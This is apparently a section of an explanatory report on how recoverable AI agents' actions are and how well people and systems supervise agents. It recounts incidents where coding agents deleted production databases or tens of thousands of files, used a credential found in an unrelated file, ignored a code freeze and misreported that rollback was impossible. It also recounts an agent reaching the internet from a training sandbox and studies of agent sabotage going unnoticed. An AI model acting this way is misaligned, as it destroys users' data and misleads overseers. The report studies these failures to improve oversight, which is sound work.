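Waghmare and Sufi reproduced this case with four small text files and three ways of recovering. Restoring the whole snapshot erased the colleague's paragraph every time. Restoring the file only if nobody had changed it since the agent's edit kept the paragraph every time, but left the agent's mistake for a person to fix. A three-way merge compared the snapshot, the agent's version and the current file to identify the colleague's changes, then removed the agent's edit while keeping the colleague's.

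The merge also can't undo an agent's edit when a later edit overlaps it on the same line. If the colleague had changed "60 days" to "60 days from delivery", a program couldn't tell what the colleague would have written had the term still been 30 days. In all four tests of this kind, the merge did not change the file and left the decision to a person. When nobody had edited the file in the meantime, all three methods restored it exactly.

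The longer a mistake goes unnoticed, the more work other people are likely to build on top of it. Recovery can therefore become harder well before a thirty-day backup expires. On a busy shared document, a snapshot may be safe to restore for only a few minutes.

The tests with Git showed a worse version of the same problem. A common way to undo the latest version is to step back by one. When a colleague had recorded a version after the agent's, stepping back removed the colleague's version from the project's history, because it was now the latest, and left the agent's mistake in place. The colleague's file survived on disk. Recovery was also incomplete when the agent had recorded its version in the middle of a merge, a procedure that combines two lines of work. Undoing that version restored the files but lost the markers showing that a merge was under way. Waghmare and Sufi had labeled this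 tool R1, and they now treat that label as conditional.

They found similar gaps in SQLite, a widely used database program. Deleting a table the agent had created usually returned the database to its earlier state. If the table used one common option for numbering rows, deleting it left behind an empty internal table, which is harmless but justifies the label "compensable". But if someone had since added a row to the agent's table, deleting the table destroyed that row too, even though the database then looked just as it had before the agent acted.

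The agent's changes to existing rows took effect before the tool returned, so there was no open transaction for a later rollback command to cancel. The system could restore the old values if it had saved them first. A reverse command that checked the current value restored the right row even when someone had since edited a different one. If someone had edited the same row, the command left the newer value in place.

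These were small tests on made-up data, with two to four variants of each case, and Waghmare and Sufi chose the cases to probe particular claims about undo. The tests don't show how often recovery fails in practice. They also leave out two people writing at the same moment, because the later edits came strictly after the agent's action. They do establish that a recovery needs two checks, one that the mistake is gone and one that everyone else's later work is still there.

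### How much an undo may cost

Recovery also takes time and money, so an agent should not be free to take an action that can be undone only at great expense. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) counts an action as reversible only if it can be undone within a budget k. The paper builds on a branch of AI planning in which one action can have several outcomes. That branch distinguishes weak reversibility, where recovery is possible from every outcome but not guaranteed, from strong reversibility, where a recovery plan is sure to succeed eventually.

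Let s be the state before the action and s′ a state the action might produce. For a given recovery plan, best(s′, s) is the cost of the cheapest successful route back from s′ to s, and worst(s′, s) is the cost of the most expensive route the plan might have to take. Then:

- an action is k-bounded weakly reversible if some plan has best(s′, s) ≤ k for every s and s′;
- an action is k-bounded strongly reversible if some plan that guarantees recovery has worst(s′, s) ≤ k for every s and s′.

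In one example, each step a shopping agent takes costs 1, except returning an item, which costs 10. Adding an item to the cart is strongly reversible within a budget of 1, because the agent can remove the item if the step works, or repeat the search if the item has become unavailable.

After the agent places an order but before the item ships, getting back to a full cart takes a cancellation, a new search and another attempt to add the item, for a total cost of 3. Once the item ships, a return costing 10 replaces the cancellation, and the total is 12. Both figures assume that the item is still available. If it isn't, the agent has to search and try again, perhaps many times, so the worst-case cost has no upper limit. The order is therefore weakly reversible within a budget of 12 but not strongly reversible within any budget.

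Whether a mistake can be undone depends largely on what counts as returning to the starting state. Canonaco and colleagues require the item to be in the cart again, which causes the endless loop. A customer who only wants a refund could stop after the cancellation, at a cost of 1, or after the return, at a cost of 10. Anyone setting such a budget has to decide first which state is worth restoring.

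Canonaco and colleagues applied the idea to 1,871 actions from standard planning problems. Their method found that 900 were at least weakly reversible, but only 383 of those had a guaranteed recovery with a fixed maximum cost. For another 506, recovery was certain eventually but its cost had no limit, though 504 of these came from a single problem. The method proved 158 actions irreversible and could not classify the remaining 813. These are abstract puzzles with invented costs, so the proportions don't carry over to office work, but the results do show that reversible actions often have no guaranteed limit on the cost of undoing them. The researchers suggest that an agent should ask a person before taking an action that has no acceptable guaranteed limit on recovery cost.

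### One command, several answers

Whether a backup exists, how much time has passed and who has seen the result can each change an action's class. In every row of this table, an agent runs the same command, which overwrites a company's price list with a faulty version.

| Circumstances | What recovery achieves | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Five minutes later, with a snapshot, and nobody else has opened the file | Everything is as it was | Reversible |
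| No snapshot, but last month's invoices show the old prices | A clerk rebuilds the list in an afternoon | Compensable |
| A snapshot exists, but colleagues have been editing the list for a week | The old prices return, and someone has to merge in a week of edits | Compensable |
| The web shop has used the list, and customers have ordered at the wrong prices | The list is right again, but the company must honor or refund the orders | Compensable |
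| The faulty version showed a supplier's confidential costs on a public page | The page is clean, but readers still know the costs | Irreversible |

The tool's name doesn't show these differences. Waghmare and Sufi, for example, closed and reopened a browser tab that held an unsaved draft. Text in a plain box came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, while text in an editor with formatting was lost in all three. No single label for "close tab" would have fitted every case, though the three setups differed in other ways, so the browsers may not be the cause.

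A company can often improve an action's class by preparing for mistakes, for example by saving a copy before each edit. Under Waghmare and Sufi's rules, such a copy can move a tool to R1 only if the system confirms before the call that the copy exists. But no backup can improve the class of an action that sends information to outsiders, because restoring the sender's data doesn't change what the recipients know.

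The published schemes classify messages differently. Patil and colleagues give deleting a Slack message as an example of undoing an action. Zhai and colleagues class a sent email as compensable, because the agent can send a correction. Waghmare and Sufi put any intended delivery of content to outsiders in R4, even if the sender can delete the stored message.

Asking what was wrong with the message resolves much of this disagreement. A correction sent an hour later repairs nearly all the harm from an email that gave the wrong time for a meeting, but almost none from one that sent the staff's salaries to a customer. Since a program may not be able to tell these emails apart, treating both as irreversible is the safer default, though it means stopping the agent over many harmless emails.

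It is also unclear what counts as disclosure. Changing a calendar entry may notify everyone invited, including people outside the company. Waghmare and Sufi classify such an action by how recoverable the change itself is and ignore the notification, but they acknowledge that a reviewer who counted notifications could reasonably choose a higher class.

### Effects outside the agent's own systems

Researchers have paid little attention to recovery of any kind. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) surveyed 435 works related to agents that keep memories and other data from one task to the next. Of these, 269 dealt with retrieving stored information, and only 27 (about 6%) offered any way to roll something back.

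The 27 works that offer rollback undo very different things. Some restore a fact in the agent's own memory, and some compensate for a half-finished task, as a saga does. The hardest kind of rollback reverses an effect outside the agent's systems, such as a payment. Ding and colleagues did not count this kind separately but say it is even rarer. The count of 27 is approximate, because when a second person labeled part of the collection, the two labelers agreed on only 11 of the 19 works that either had marked as offering rollback. But the gap between 269 and 27 is too wide for labeling errors to explain. The survey covers mostly research, so it doesn't show how many commercial products can reverse an external action.

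Rolling back the agent's own state can make an outside effect worse. Suppose an agent pays an invoice and then runs into trouble, so its supervisor restores a checkpoint, a saved copy of the agent's state, from just before the payment. The money has already left the account, but the restored state has no record of the payment, so the agent tries to pay the invoice again. Payment services can often catch a repeat if the two requests are identical, but a language model tends to write the request slightly differently each time, so the service may treat the second one as new.

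Ding and colleagues describe the same danger for permissions, where an agent that returns to an earlier state may reuse an approval it has already used up. The remedy they report is to keep a record of irreversible effects outside the state that gets restored. When the agent reaches the payment a second time, the software gives it the recorded result and sends nothing to the bank.

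## How much harm is done before anyone can react?

An AI agent can do serious damage in seconds, often before a person notices a problem. In all three deletion incidents described here, nobody stopped the agent in time. The lasting harm depended mostly on whether the data was still recoverable when someone looked for it.

A supervisor's reaction time has three parts: noticing that something is wrong, deciding what to do, and making the agent stop. If an agent takes r harmful actions per second, the number it completes before it stops is

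N = r × (t_notice + t_decide + t_stop)

unless it runs out of things to damage first.

The intervention window, the time before the harm becomes permanent, depends on the system the agent is changing, however fast the supervisor is. If W is its length, a supervisor can repair a mistake only if

t_notice + t_decide + t_repair ≤ W

The time it takes to stop the agent doesn't appear in the second formula, because stopping it brings nothing back.

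The time limit for undoing an action runs separately for each action. If an agent wrongly deletes files every night and the trash keeps them for 30 days, a quarterly review comes too late to recover most of them, but those deleted in the last 30 nights can still be restored.

### A database deleted in nine seconds

PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On Friday, April 24, 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, wrote a first-hand account the next day, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Railway, which hosted the database, gave its own first-hand account in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

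According to Crane, the agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a separate setup for testing changes. It ran into a credential that didn't match and decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the storage that holds a database. This required a token, a long password that lets one program send commands to another, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it could also delete volumes, including the one with the production data.

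The agent sent a single request, and Railway's system carried it out without requiring confirmation. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds. A supervisor watching the screen could have done very little, and a stop button would have been useless once the request had gone through.

Crane noticed quickly and contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. That would have been soon enough for most deletions on Railway, because the company's dashboard, the website where customers manage their projects, gave them 48 hours to undo the deletion of a volume. But the agent had used Railway's API, the interface for other programs, and Abdelwahab confirms that a deletion made there ran at once, "with no way to undo it". If the agent had used the dashboard, Crane's quick response would have limited the harm to a brief outage.

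The two accounts differ on whether the data was recovered, mainly because Crane wrote first. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether recovery was possible, and PocketOS was running on a three-month-old backup. Anyone who reads only his post will conclude that three months of reservations were lost. Abdelwahab later wrote that Railway had recovered the database and that the customer had all its data back. Tom's Hardware also reported the recovery in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*, published the same week as its first story about the loss.

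They also disagree about the backups. Crane believed the recent ones had been deleted with the volume, because Railway wrote in its documentation that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Abdelwahab says the deletion only made them look unavailable on the website, and that Railway also keeps "disaster backups" for every customer in a separate location.

Customers couldn't have counted on those disaster backups, though. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's support forum, another customer asked for any copy of a database from before the evening of April 13, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion. A Railway employee replied that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent, and didn't mention disaster backups. If a customer can't find out whether a copy exists, there may still be time to intervene without anyone knowing it.

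Recovering all the data didn't undo all the harm. On the Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars from businesses that had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping those businesses reconstruct their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. The payment system was still billing some newer customers who were missing from the restored database. A business that depends on its data every hour starts losing money long before the data becomes unrecoverable, which is the point usually used to measure the intervention window.

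The accounts conflict again over how much access the token gave. Crane writes that Railway's tokens can't be limited, so each one works for everything. Abdelwahab lists narrower types, including tokens for a single project or environment, and says PocketOS's token had the broadest scope. Both may be partly right, because the narrower tokens limit where a token works, while Crane's main complaint was that a token made for changing domains could also delete databases. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's token page didn't make the choice obvious, and that the easiest path produced a token with more access than the work required.

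Railway then changed its API so that all deletions can be undone for 48 hours, as on the dashboard, and delayed the deletion of backups as well. It also promised to make the scope of each token clearer. These changes extended the intervention window from zero to two days but did not make the agent more careful or Crane faster.

Abdelwahab wrote that "this issue can't happen moving forward", but that is true only of deletions that go through Railway. In another forum thread, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had wiped a set of tables with a command inside the database asked for the kind of rescue PocketOS had received. The reply was that these were "two very different scenarios", because the agent in the PocketOS case had deleted a whole volume through Railway's own system. An agent with the password to a database can still empty it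 without sending Railway a deletion request.

### 48,000 files in 103 seconds

In September 2026 a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a working project in 103 seconds. The post has since disappeared, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. Antipov (2026) gives the most detailed account of the post in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* and notes that nobody has independently confirmed the scale of the loss.

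The developer had been using the agent to repair software for analyzing historical stock-option prices. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) reports that the developer had told the agent not to change the original files, and that the first ten of eleven repair jobs went well. The last job was to rebuild the "mirror", a copy of the project for testing repairs.

Antipov writes that an existing script couldn't refresh the mirror in place, so the agent wrote its own script to delete the old copy first. The old copy contained 614 junctions, which are Windows links that look like ordinary folders but lead somewhere else on the disk. The script followed them into the real project and deleted the files it found there. According to its log, it deleted 55,550 files, of which 7,332 belonged to the old mirror and were meant to be deleted.

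The agent noticed its mistake and promptly and honestly told the developer to stop and read its message because it had broken something. By then the script had finished, and it was too late to save any of the files.

Requiring approval might not have helped either. The developer had asked for a new mirror, and deleting the old one is a sensible first step. To refuse the script, the developer would have had to read the code and realize that it didn't treat junctions as links.

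Recovery was difficult because the deletion also reached the folder where Git keeps the project's history. InternetUA reports that Git could still list thousands of file names but no longer had their contents. The developer had no up-to-date copy on another machine, and SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes the file history as unrecoverable. Other Reddit users suggested file-recovery software, which can sometimes find deleted files until new data overwrites them. The time available for this kind of recovery is not fixed, and continuing to use the computer shortens it.

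None of these accounts reports that the files were recovered or that Anthropic changed Claude Code in response. The advice afterwards was to keep a copy elsewhere. Antipov adds that Claude Code's built-in sandbox doesn't work on Windows without an additional Linux layer. A sandbox that blocked writing outside the mirror could have prevented the loss even if nobody understood the script.

### An earlier warning at Replit

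A similar incident in July 2025 had already drawn wide attention. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an app with the coding agent of Replit, a company that lets people create software by describing it. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, which meant the agent was not to change anything. The agent still deleted the production database, which held records on more than a thousand executives. It could reach that database because Replit did not yet separate a project's development data from its live data.

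When Lemkin asked about recovery, the agent told him that a rollback wouldn't work, but it worked when he tried it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologized and said the company was separating development databases from production ones and working on a mode in which the agent could plan without changing anything.

At both Replit and PocketOS, the person responsible at first believed that recent data was permanently lost, although a usable copy existed. A supervisor who believes this may stop looking, or may start rebuilding in a way that makes recovery harder. Supervisors therefore take longer to decide what to do, and make more mistakes, when nobody has established in advance what can be restored, and the agent that caused the damage is a poor source of that information.

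### What a 35-second stop can achieve

Stopping is the easiest of the three parts of reaction time to speed up with better engineering. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system for halting the models its researchers run, including those in training and evaluation. The system stops a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. OpenAI gave the same limit in *Managing frontier AI risk*, its November 2026 account of how it handles its most capable models.

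凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains where the 35 seconds come from. A monitoring system sends Control Room the ID of the job to stop. The next time that job requests output from a model, the software running the model checks whether the job still has permission and blocks the request if it doesn't. The delay occurs because the software keeps a temporary copy of recent permissions, which can be slightly out of date. OpenAI wants to make the stop instant. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the software blocks all requests for model output until the service is working again.

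Even a 35-second delay can allow a lot of damage. Suppose the agent that deleted the developer's files had had a switch like this, and someone had decided to use it the moment the deletion began. The script deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds, or about 466 a second, so it would have deleted roughly 16,300 files, about a third of the total, before the stop took effect. This example combines two unrelated systems for illustration: Control Room governs OpenAI's research jobs, not Claude Code on a developer's computer.

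The real outcome could well have been worse. Control Room refuses a job's next request to the model, but a deletion script makes no such requests once it is running, so Control Room would not have stopped it. To stop a program that an agent has already started, a supervisor needs a way to end that program or remove its access to the files.

The 35 seconds also start only after a person or program has decided to intervene. In September 2026, OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop an agent that had reached the internet from a training sandbox (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*). The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* describes the company's plan for the stages before intervention. Automated monitors pass anything suspicious to an automated investigator, which can page staff. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within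 30 minutes, and a run stops if staff can't clear the alert in that time.

If noticing and deciding take 30 minutes and stopping takes 35 seconds, making the stop instant would shorten the total by only about 2%. Letting a program make the decision is more effective. OpenAI now does this for the kind of incident that took two and a half hours. A training job stops automatically when monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Automatic stops suit training jobs because a false alarm usually wastes only some time. A company would be more reluctant to let a program halt an agent serving its customers.

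### When is watching cheaper than asking?

Whether to supervise an action or require approval for it depends on what each costs and how much harm each prevents. The following comparison is this report's own, and its prices are invented. It uses seven quantities:

- p is the chance that an action is wrong.
- a is the cost of having a person approve one action.
- m is the cost of monitoring one action.
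- d is the share of wrong actions that approval catches.
- q is the chance that a supervisor notices a wrong action while repair is still possible.
- R is the cost of the repair.
- H is the harm if nobody repairs it.

With approval, every action costs a. A wrong action that the person refuses does no harm, and one that the person misses does the full harm H. The expected cost per action is

a + p(1 − d)H

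With supervision, every action costs m. If the supervisor notices a mistake in time, the company pays for the repair, and otherwise it suffers the full harm. The expected cost per action is

m + p[qR + (1 − q)H]

Supervision is cheaper when the second amount is smaller than the first. Rearranging gives

a − m > p[qR + (d − q)H]

The left side is what the company saves per action by not asking first. The right side is the expected extra loss from acting first, which is negative if supervision prevents more harm than asking would.

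Suppose one action in a thousand is wrong (p = 0.001), approval costs $0.50 (about 33 seconds of work at $55 an hour) and monitoring costs $0.05. Suppose also that d is 0.136, the share of planted dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers refused. We can then compare a mistake in an ordinary file edit, which a supervisor has a good chance of catching and repairing, with an irreversible loss of a million dollars.

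| | File edit | Irreversible loss |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of noticing in time (q) | 0.9 | 0 |
| Cost of repair (R) | $50 | No repair possible |
| Harm if unrepaired (H) | $200 | $1,000,000 |
| Saving from not asking (a − m) | $0.45 | $0.45 |
| Expected extra loss from acting first | −$0.11 | $136 |
| Total expected cost with approval | $0.67 | $864.50 |
| Total expected cost with supervision | $0.12 | $1,000.05 |

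Supervision is much better than approval for the file edit, and would still be better if approval cost nothing extra. It costs less to run, and it leaves less harm because a supervisor repairs nine mistakes in ten, while an approver catches about one in seven.

For the irreversible loss, approval saves about $136 per action, far more than the fifty cents it costs. With these figures, approval is worth its cost for any irreversible action that could do more than about $3,300 of harm (0.45 / (0.001 × 0.136)). That threshold would be lower if mistakes were more common or the approver more careful.

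But approval can be the better of the two options and still be a poor safeguard against the million-dollar loss. With nobody checking, the expected loss is $1,000 per action. An approver who catches 13.6% of mistakes reduces it only to $864, and one who catches 59.6%, the share that people blocked in Yan's experiment, would still leave it at $404.

The formula also shows how good a supervisor has to be. If approval and monitoring cost the same, supervision is cheaper whenever

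q > dH / (H − R)

provided that the harm is larger than the cost of repair. For the file edit the threshold is about 0.18. When repair is very cheap compared with the harm, the condition is simply that the supervisor catches a larger share of mistakes in time than the approver would have caught beforehand. Against an approver who catches 13.6%, that isn't a high standard, but a supervisor can't meet it if the window closes within seconds.

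The comparison treats each action separately, although one bad script can delete thousands of files. It also assumes that nobody catches a mistake after approving it, but a company could require approval first and still review the action later. Averages can mislead, too, because a large company might accept a small chance of losing a million dollars, while the same loss could close a small one. The small company would have good reason to spend more on approval than the formula suggests.

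Making the harm repairable can help far more than choosing between supervision and approval. Suppose the million-dollar loss is a deleted database, and the hosting company introduces a 48-hour delay like Railway's. If this raises the chance of noticing in time from 0 to 0.9, and a repair costs $5,000, the expected loss under supervision falls from $1,000 per action to about $105, roughly an eighth of the expected loss with the approval gate alone. If the chance of someone noticing the deletion within those 48 hours were only 0.1, the expected loss would still be about $900, slightly more than with approval.

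## Do supervisors notice when an agent goes wrong?

People who monitor machines often miss rare faults, and they tend to get worse at spotting them the longer they watch and the more reliable the machine is. People who supervise AI agents face the same problem, often while following several agents at once. AI supervisors can read every action without getting bored, but they can't always save a failing run once they notice it.

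### Early research on monitoring

Psychologists began studying the problem during the Second World War, when radar operators were missing signals late in their shifts. The British psychologist Norman Mackworth asked volunteers to watch a pointer step around a blank clock face for two hours and press a key whenever it made a double jump. They missed about one jump in six during the first half hour and about one in four after that. Unlike Anthropic's permission-prompt experiment, Mackworth's followed the same people throughout.

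In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that better automation doesn't remove the difficulty. Her paper "Ironies of Automation" is about industrial plants and reports no experiment. A plant automates the routine work and keeps an operator to take over when something unusual happens. But an operator who no longer does the routine work loses the skill and the feel for the process that taking over requires. As the automation improves, the operator gets less practice and the remaining emergencies become more unusual.

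In 1995, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris asked participants to choose routes for a car journey with varying amounts of help from a computer, from none to full automation. When the computer failed, people who had relied on full automation took longer to make their next decision than people who had been deciding for themselves, and they had understood less of what was going on.

These results apply more to watching an agent live than to reviewing its work afterwards. A reviewer can start fresh and stop after twenty minutes, which avoids most of the decline that Mackworth measured, but choosing when to review doesn't help someone who is out of practice. An agent's mistakes can also be harder to recognize. Anyone watching Mackworth's clock could recognize a double jump, but an office manager can read the line "deleted contract_v2.pdf" and not see that the deletion was a mistake.

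### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is the US Army's main air and missile defense system. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot units engaged nine enemy missiles and two friendly aircraft. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, recounts that the system classified a British Tornado as a missile that homes in on radar and a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. Nobody stopped either launch, and three aircrew died.

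Hawley, an Army psychologist, studied the shootdowns for a general who was worried about operators' "lack of vigilance". His team traced much of the fault to decisions other people had made years earlier. Tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft, but developers never fully fixed the problem and operators weren't warned about it in training. Operators are unlikely to notice an error they don't know the system can make. Units also practiced fixed routines in a culture that valued "trusting the system without question", and the Army often put inexperienced people in key positions.

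Over 25 years the Army added automation step by step, and the crew went from operating the system to overseeing it without any single decision to make them supervisors. Training and staffing stayed much the same. A company can drift the same way with an agent by granting it permissions one at a time.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, also found causes unrelated to attention. The electronic system that identifies friendly aircraft performed very poorly, and some batteries had only weak links even to their own headquarters. The board cautioned that there was often too little data to establish exactly what had failed. But it did criticize the largely automatic operating procedure, which would suit a heavy missile attack but not a sky full of friendly planes.

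In the 30 days that the board examined, the coalition flew about 41,000 sorties and Patriots engaged nine enemy missiles. Patriots also shot down two friendly aircraft, or about one per 20,000 sorties. That error rate seems very low, but real targets were so rare that the two errors made up 18% of the US engagements. A crew could have watched friendly planes pass safely for weeks and reasonably concluded that the system could tell them from missiles.

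The board recommended giving operators more control. Hawley's team wanted that and much better training, because a person who accepts whatever the machine recommends isn't really in control of it. Hawley (2017, quoted in Breaking Defense) later went further, writing that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system".

### How many agents can one person supervise?

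Researchers who study robots have a measure for this, called fan-out, which Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, define as the number of robots that one person can operate at once. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, calculate it from two quantities. Neglect time (NT) is how long a machine keeps working acceptably after the person last attended to it. Interaction effort (IE) is, roughly, the time the person then has to spend on it. Fan-out (FO) is

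FO = (IE + NT) / IE

Suppose a coding agent works usefully for 12 minutes between checks, and each check takes 3 minutes. Then FO = (3 + 12) / 3 = 5. The supervisor finishes checking the fifth agent after 15 minutes, when the first needs attention again.

Few people would manage all five. Olsen and Goodrich point out that interaction effort grows with the number of machines, because the person has to remember what each one was doing. If that lengthens each check to 5 minutes, fan-out drops to 3.4. Adding agents may also achieve nothing if the job doesn't divide into enough separate pieces.

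People also have to guess how long they can leave a machine alone. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) separates the time a robot can work unattended from the time its operator thinks it can. The two most common models for predicting how many robots a person can handle don't make this distinction, and in the paper's experiment both overestimated the number people handled.

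In the coding example, it is a problem to guess either too low or too high how long an agent can be trusted. A supervisor who trusts each agent for only 6 minutes can look after three of them. Leaving each agent for 30 minutes nominally raises that to eleven, but each will be on track for only 15 minutes of every 33. On average, five agents will be making progress, the same number as before, and the other six will be stuck or doing something wrong.

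Safety depends heavily on which of those two things the six are doing. The simple robot in Olsen and Goodrich's example stops at an obstacle and waits for help. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database didn't stop, and it needed only nine seconds. With five agents and three-minute checks, a supervisor can be away from any one of them for 12 minutes. That is soon enough to restore a file from the trash but much too late to stop an immediate, permanent deletion. A safe fan-out therefore depends on the shortest intervention window among the actions the agents can take, regardless of how long they usually work without trouble.

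Developers who run several coding agents seem to settle on about three. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 experienced users in their own research organization at Microsoft. Eight usually ran three sessions at once, and all 14 described the coordination and monitoring as a burden. They sometimes found that an agent had been waiting for them to answer a question they hadn't seen. They most often missed error messages and requests for clarification, which needed the quickest response.

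Long and colleagues then built a planning tool with a dashboard that shows which agents are running, finished or waiting. They tested it on 16 developers, most of them fairly new to running agents in parallel, who worked for up to 20 minutes with it and up to 20 without it. The tool helped a lot with getting through the work:

| Measure | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
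| Most agents running at once (average) | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| "I noticed when agents finished or needed me" (1 to 7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Feeling in control of the agents (1 to 7) | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Success in redirecting an agent (1 to 7) | 3.94 | 4.13 |

The last two differences were small enough to be chance. The last three rows are participants' own ratings, and nobody had to review the agents' code. The experiment therefore tested whether people notice that an agent is waiting, which a program can detect and display. It's much harder to build a warning light for an agent that has misunderstood its task and keeps working without signaling a problem.

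Long and colleagues cite a study of more than 100 developers in which 94% failed to detect sabotage by a coding agent. Even when a monitor had warned them, 56% accepted malicious code, and some said they "didn't dwell on" the alert. Deliberate sabotage should be harder to spot than an honest mistake, so developers may miss a smaller share of problems in ordinary work. But that difficulty is a weaker explanation for the 56% who accepted malicious code after a warning.

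An agent can be easier to supervise without being more accurate. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) compares two systems whose accuracy when working alone differed by only 0.3 percentage points. For each system to reach the 76% reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of the first system's work and 29.6% of the second's. Over 10,000 tasks, the second system would need 960 fewer reviews. The most likely reason is that it gave better signals about which results were doubtful.

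A company may not realize that its supervisors have fallen behind. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this condition "oversight saturation" and warns that it can start long before anything visibly fails. Reviewers still click "approve", so the records look the same as they did when people were reading carefully.

### Does supervising agents wear down the skills it needs?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They go further by claiming that the way companies now design agents makes people worse at overseeing them ("oversight degrades the overseer").

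They argue that a user has to pursue a goal with the agent while also judging whether each step is correct and safe, from a dense stream of text that arrives faster than anyone can read it. To keep up, people take shortcuts, such as treating the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it will do, or assuming that code is right because it passes its tests. As people do less of the work themselves, they get less practice at the skills needed to catch mistakes. Someone who learns a job with an agent from the start may never acquire those skills.

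Mitchell and colleagues then describe a feedback loop. Developers often train and evaluate models partly on how users respond. If a tired user approves a plan without reading it and the developer counts that approval as a success, training will favor plans that are easy to approve. Later models would then write smoother, more confident summaries, which users would check even less.

Studies in several fields show that people lean too heavily on automated advice, as in the Patriot case. The evidence that overseeing agents wears down skills over months or years is much thinner, because the paper relies partly on users' own reports and on research into other uses of AI, such as essay writing. Long-term studies would be useful in the running of computer networks, but *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) found none in that field devoted mainly to how people fare over time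 with a working agent. Mitchell and colleagues call the feedback loop "potential" and don't present a case in which someone measured it.

They also respond to the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, by arguing that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions. But not every lost skill matters for oversight. The office manager can safely forget how to rename 4,000 files by hand, as long as the manager can still recognize a signed contract and knows why it matters.

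Mitchell and colleagues want developers and employers to design with the supervisor's attention in mind. Developers could have users write down their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, or group related actions so they can be judged together. Employers could schedule breaks, rotate staff, and have people regularly do the underlying work without AI. They could also drop output targets that reward quick approval, and avoid assigning oversight to anyone who gains when the agent's work is approved.

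One of their proposals, the "canary", would also help a company measure the problem. A canary is a known error that someone plants in an agent's output to see whether the supervisor catches it. Anthropic's experiment, which displayed a dangerous command that would never run, was a one-time version of this. If a company planted 50 canaries over three months and its supervisors caught 20 in time to fix them, it could estimate their chance of noticing at roughly 40%. Canaries also make bad actions less rare, which gives supervisors a reason to keep looking.

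Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that measuring supervisors is a form of workplace surveillance, that managers could use the results to judge performance, and that a measure tends to become less useful once people aim for it. Supervisors might learn to spot planted errors without getting any better at spotting real ones. The proposals come mostly from research in other fields, and the paper doesn't test how well they work together on agents.

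### Mistakes that agents correct themselves

A supervisor who notices a mistake may still do better to wait, because the agent may correct it unaided. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,259 recorded runs of agents using websites and desktop software. Two models marked the errors and three researchers checked the results. The agents made 1,403 errors and corrected 725 of them (52%) without help.

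In one run, an agent looking up a flight typed "SEA", for Seattle, into the browser's address bar instead of the departure field. It recognized the problem one step later and soon reopened the airline's site to try again. A person who intervened at the first mistake would have interrupted an agent that was about to fix it.

Agents corrected 54.8% of their errors on desktop tasks but only 32.8% on web tasks. Recovery was usually quick, with a median of two steps on desktop tasks and three on web tasks, though one error took 78 steps. On desktop tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 corrected 65.9% of its errors and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet corrected 45.6%. These models are all well behind the current ones, so today's agents may correct more.

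Correcting only some errors seems to help little. Agents finished the task in 60.0% of runs where they corrected every error, 18.0% where they corrected only some, and 20.6% where they corrected none. Easier tasks probably account for part of the gap, because agents are more likely both to correct their errors and to finish.

Waiting is useful only if the supervisor can tell which errors will last. Duan and colleagues trained a program to predict this from the few steps leading up to each error. Depending on the model, it identified between 59% and 75% of the errors that the agent would fail to correct. A supervisor who relied on it would wait in vain for the agent to correct the rest. The study tested only the predictions, without intervening, so it is unknown whether waiting would have improved the results.

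"Corrected" also means only that the agent removed the obstacle and got back on course. That is good enough when the error was text in the wrong box. But an agent that emails a contract to the wrong client and then sends it to the right one has also recovered in this sense, even though the wrong client still has the contract. Waiting for an agent to correct itself is sensible while its actions are reversible but risky once one of them isn't.

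### Can an AI supervisor do better?

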